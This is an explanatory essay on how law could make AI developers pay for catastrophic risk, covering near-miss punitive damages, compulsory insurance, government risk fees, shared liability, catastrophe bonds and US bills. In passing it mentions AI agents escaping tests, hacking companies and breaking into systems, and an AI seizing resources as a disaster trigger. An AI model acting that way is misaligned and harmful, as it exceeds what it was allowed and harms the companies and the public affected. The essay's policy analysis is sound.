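Lawmakers and judges wrote the rules that let developers avoid paying for some harms, and they could change those rules. Catastrophes are the hardest case, because a lawsuit recovers little from a company that can't pay. Most proposals therefore try to charge developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

### Damages for near misses

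Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, wants courts to add punitive damages against developers when their AI systems cause accidents that could have been far worse. He explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that these damages would reflect the greater danger.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident the developer could pay for, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm that nobody could pay for. The expected unpayable harm is $10 million. The payable accident follows only one release in 1,000, so each one must carry 1,000 times that amount, or $10 billion, on top of ordinary compensation:

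extra damages = (q × U) ÷ p

Here q is the probability of the unpayable harm, U is its size and p is the probability of the payable accident. Weil would apply most of the extra damages to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. An agent escaping from a test and hacking a company would probably qualify, but a chatbot inventing a refund policy wouldn't.

The result depends heavily on q, which nobody can measure.

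| Chance of the unpayable harm | Expected unpayable harm | Extra damages for each payable accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1 trillion |

The extra damages are meant to overcome the limit on what a developer can pay, but an award of $1 trillion would itself bankrupt most developers. Weil estimates that current insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold for unpayable harm and raise it for any developer that proved it could buy more insurance.

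Weil expects experts to testify for each side, and he points out that juries already put figures on pain and suffering. They would have to estimate only how much danger the developer should have foreseen when it released this model, not the overall chance that AI causes human extinction. Individual awards could be badly wrong, he argues, as long as they are about right on average, because a developer planning a release cares about what it can expect to pay.

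This works less well if the developer can't pay the high awards. Suppose the right figure is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $10 billion would pay either $1 billion or its entire $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If the accident did $50 million of harm, an award of nine times that would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of the $10 billion.

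*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that some catastrophic dangers may have no smaller accidents associated with them. Trout also thinks a developer would learn so little from a jury's award about what to fix that good lawyers might be a safer investment than safety work. OpenAI might not have reported the Medicare breach if it had risked a $10 billion penalty by doing so.

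### Compulsory insurance, as for nuclear power

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry can owe for an accident, but requires reactor owners to arrange the money in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of funding.

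| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Contributions after an accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. But compensation for a very large accident could be slow, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, and collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

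The system has worked well for small accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet required the reactor owners' contributions.

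*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI. The developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so victims wouldn't have to work out whether to blame the developer, a software company or a deployer. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to buy insurance.

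Compulsory insurance would help with developers' overconfidence as well as their inability to pay. Trout argues that the developers that succeed are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they hesitate least. An insurance premium is a definite cost today, however small the company believes the risk to be.

Trout also hopes that insurers would improve safety. Because they would have to pool their money to offer enough cover, no competitor could undercut them by copying their research. The nuclear industry's inspection body, set up after Three Mile Island, shows how much influence a private organization can have. It once told a utility's board and the government regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

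Insurers don't sell nearly enough cover. Trout mentions a cap of $200 billion, above which developers would probably cut back their activity instead of taking more care. He later estimates that a company can buy at most $20 billion of cover, a tenth of that amount. But under Price-Anderson, private insurers provide only about 3% of the money, and reactor owners provide the rest. If insurers covered $20 billion and five AI developers shared the remaining $180 billion, each would owe up to $36 billion after a disaster. Some of the largest technology companies could probably pay this, but a smaller developer couldn't.

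Deciding which disasters count would also be harder for AI than for nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines the international Paris Convention on nuclear liability, which combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the national government and €300 million from governments acting together. It warns that a similar system for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can detect a radiation leak, but if criminals use a chatbot to plan an attack on a power grid, people could argue for years about whether AI caused the blackout.

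*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends comparing AI with civilian nuclear power. It accepts that nuclear weapons are a poor model, partly because governments control them centrally and physical limits constrain them. It also concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident. A law could reduce this uncertainty by listing the events it covers, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, but developers would then be liable only for disasters that lawmakers had anticipated.

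Insurance up to $200 billion would still cover only 2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The earlier example considered a $300 million safeguard against a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such a catastrophe. Without the safeguard, the developer and its insurer would together expect to lose only $20 million a year.

### A government fee for risks nobody can insure

Trout proposes that the government insure against catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover, and charge developers for the risk. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run.

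In the safeguard example, a fee that matched the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. If the $300 million safeguard eliminated the danger, and with it the fee, buying it would save the developer $700 million. Because the developer would pay in advance, the fee would work even for the risk of extinction. Trout accepts that the scheme can also be seen as a tax on risk.

The government would set the fee by estimating the cost of various disasters and surveying experts, including the developers, about how likely each one is. To encourage honest answers, it would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and the method pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. If respondents predict that 15% of the group will choose "1 in 1,000" but 30% do, those who chose it earn a bonus. People tend to expect their own view to be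 more common than others expect it to be, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a bonus.

A developer could still gain by understating the danger, since a lower fee may be worth more than any bonus. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and make sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Developers might also agree to give low estimates, so he would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

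Even honest experts can be wrong, and if they put the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be only $100 million and the developer would skip the safeguard. If they put it at 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $10 billion, which might stop useful development. The survey must also distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trout's sample question is about the danger from a model trained with a given amount of computing power, but a developer has little reason to add a safeguard unless the experts consider it when they answer.

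The US government's indemnity for nuclear plants has had this problem. Trout notes that the government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

Trout wants to spend some of the fees on safety research. The government would add to developers' contributions through *quadratic funding*, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, including $20 million from the government. If one developer gave $5 million, the project would receive only $5 million. Because the formula favours projects with many supporters, it favours research that helps the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

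### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the other leading developers should pay the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, based on measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on the American state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails, using money from the surviving insurers.

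Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has four rivals worth $5 trillion in total, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The developer still can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its incentive doesn't change. The rivals now expect to lose $500 million a year between them, so together they would gain by paying for the $300 million safeguard. But each would expect to lose only $125 million on average, so none would pay for it alone.

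Friedman expects the developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on standards and auditing each other. They know more than a regulator and can act faster. But their agreements might need an exemption from competition law, and they could use them to keep out new companies. The developers would also have to show each other how they build and test their models, which they normally keep secret.

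Sharing the cost can encourage moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous one buy its technology. Rivals could instead contribute earlier through loans that the developer must repay. He adds that the public already bears the cost when a developer can't pay, and that rivals can object to recklessness more effectively than the public can.

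A greater weakness is that computing power and revenue measure a developer's size better than its caution, so a small, reckless developer could owe less than a large, careful one. Friedman also acknowledges that sharing the cost of damages achieves little if victims can rarely prove that a developer is liable.

### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Insurers already use *catastrophe bonds* to transfer the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, and a developer would pay them a high rate of interest. If an AI disaster specified in the bond's terms occurred, the investors would lose their money, which would go towards compensation.

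The interest would depend partly on an independent rating of the developer's safety, so careful developers would pay less. The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand a further four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on interest, they could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

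The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, but the amounts are too small to change much. With $100 million of cover, a developer that improved its rating enough to cut its rate from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. That could pay for some extra testing, but not for a safeguard that costs hundreds of millions.

The bond must also specify what counts as a disaster. If investors lose their money only after a court finds the developer responsible, victims could wait years to be paid. An automatic trigger, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might go off after a harmless event or miss a real disaster. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when the trigger goes off and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

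Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely causes a stock market crash. But an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time as the bonds. AI Frontiers replies that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. It also argues that a lack of buyers would suggest that the danger is greater than developers assume. But investors might also stay away because they don't trust the safety ratings.

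### Where legislation stands

The law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its August tracker of selected federal AI legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns intimate images posted without consent. Congress has several other proposals before it.

| Proposal | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Introduced September 2025 | Create a federal right to sue over defective AI |
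| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Draft, March 2026 | Make developers liable for negligence and, in some cases, without fault |
| White House framework | Published March 2026 | Limit developers' exposure to penalties when others misuse their models |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Draft, June 2026 | Require audits and freeze state laws on AI development for three years |
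| Proposal by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | No text published by mid-September 2026 | Create a duty to prevent catastrophes and override state AI laws |
| Hawley's bill on rogue agents | Announced September 2026 | Make developers liable for reckless design |

The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over harm the systems cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. That would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI disputes in court. According to National Law Review, victims could base their claims on a defective design, missing warnings, a broken promise or strict liability. They would have four years to sue, and the act would also cover harm from before it became law. A deployer could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and able to pay, which would move more of the cost to developers.

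Blackburn's draft goes further in some ways. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) reports that the draft covers financial and reputational harm, for which victims now struggle to get compensation. Victims wouldn't have to describe a better design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

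Senator Josh Hawley is planning a bill in response to the recent break-ins by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, which is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would add little for victims who can already sue for negligence. At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to make developers strictly liable instead. He also warned that hacking laws may not cover AI agents because prosecutors must often prove intent, a standard written for people.

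States have considered both expanding and limiting developers' liability. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island, S 358, would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models. In California, the original version of SB 813 offered developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their safety work.

Congress seems unlikely to pass legislation soon. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* predicts that none of the competing proposals will advance in the near term. At Hawley's hearing, his fellow Republicans mostly stressed the need to stay ahead of China, while Democrats called for mandatory safety standards. On 7 October, a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

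### How a cap or shield can make the public pay

Some of these measures would reduce the risk developers bear. A cap limits what a developer can owe, a shield blocks certain claims against it, and a government backstop pays for losses above a set amount. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have called for a federal backstop for AI.

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act consider its cap on nuclear liability a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, so victims or taxpayers would have to bear more than $42 billion. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims a source of money, which a lawsuit against a bankrupt company can't offer.

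Trout argues that a cap doesn't weaken incentives if it is well above what the developer could pay anyway. A $200 billion cap met this condition for Anthropic when the company was worth $60 billion. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the same cap would remove 90% of what its owners could lose in a catastrophe. In the safeguard example, Anthropic's expected penalty would fall from $200 million to $20 million a year. Lawmakers who want to preserve the incentive would have to raise the cap as developers grow.

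A government backstop can have the same effect as a cap. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the government agrees to pay everything above $20 billion. The expected cost to taxpayers is $800 million a year, and the developer has less reason to prevent the damage. The government could restore the incentive by charging the developer a yearly fee of $800 million that fell as the danger fell.

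Taxpayers may end up paying for a disaster even if the government has refused to offer a backstop, because governments usually help the victims or rescue an essential industry. Trout therefore describes the government as already an insurer of last resort that collects no premiums. If the government set the terms in advance, it could at least charge for the risk.

The groups asking for a backstop may want different things from it. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* describes an earlier debate over a backstop for large cyberattacks. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, wanted a narrow one, perhaps because a broad one would compete with its own emergency fund. An association of risk managers, whose members buy insurance, wanted one that covered the whole economy, which would have made their policies cheaper.

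A liability shield can leave victims with the cost of harm even when the developer could easily pay. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* reports that the White House wants to protect developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, though it is unclear how far this protection would go. A broad shield could protect a developer that had skipped a cheap safeguard to keep its model from helping terrorists. Some people in government and the industry oppose a shield because they think developers manage their risks because of the threat of liability.

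### Safety rules set in advance

Lawmakers could also require safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Steven Shavell compared such rules with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that liability works well when companies know more than the government about the risks and the cost of reducing them, and that it has lower administrative costs because the legal system acts only when harm occurs. Rules work better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, for example because victims can't trace the cause.

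A rule backed by a fine that developers can pay can prevent harm too large for them to compensate. If the $300 million safeguard were compulsory and inspectors caught half of the developers that skipped it, a fine of more than $600 million, a tiny fraction of the $10 trillion at stake, would be enough to make developers comply. The inspectors would only have to show that the safeguard was missing, not that its absence had hurt anyone.

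A rule can also reduce the pressure to race, because it delays every developer it covers. But an American rule wouldn't cover Chinese developers, which is why the Republicans at Hawley's hearing were reluctant to support new rules.

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan shows how such rules might work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish plans for managing severe risks and let independent auditors check them every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. If skipping the $300 million safeguard counted as a single violation and drew the maximum fine for a full year, the expected fine would match the savings only if auditors caught at least 82% of offenders. A developer could also leave an expensive safeguard out of its plan, unless the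 law required that safeguard.

Weil objects to relying on such rules mainly because governments don't know which steps would make AI safe, and even the leading developers don't fully know. Liability leaves the companies to find out. In AXRP, he says that a developer that saw even a one in a million chance of extinction should wait until better tools became available, and he wants the threat of damages to make it wait. Friedman adds that new technology can quickly make a rule outdated. For example, if a law required audits only for models above a certain size, developers might soon build smaller models that were just as dangerous.

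Some useful rules require less knowledge. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended that outside evaluators work inside AI companies during development, and that developers keep their agents' written reasoning. Both measures would help regulators learn more and make it easier for victims to prove what went wrong.

Rules and liability can also work together, so that a developer that follows an inadequate rule still has to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell favoured combining them, and Weil accepts safety rules as long as they don't replace lawsuits. He wants any new law to explicitly preserve victims' right to sue. Otherwise, Congress could weaken liability while adding safety rules, especially if it overrides state laws.

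The government could stop a model's release even if nobody knows how to make the model safe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would give it this power and let developers challenge its decisions in federal court. In court, officials would have to defend their judgement of a model against the company that built it and knows it best. In mid-September, the negotiators hadn't agreed on who would run the safety tests.
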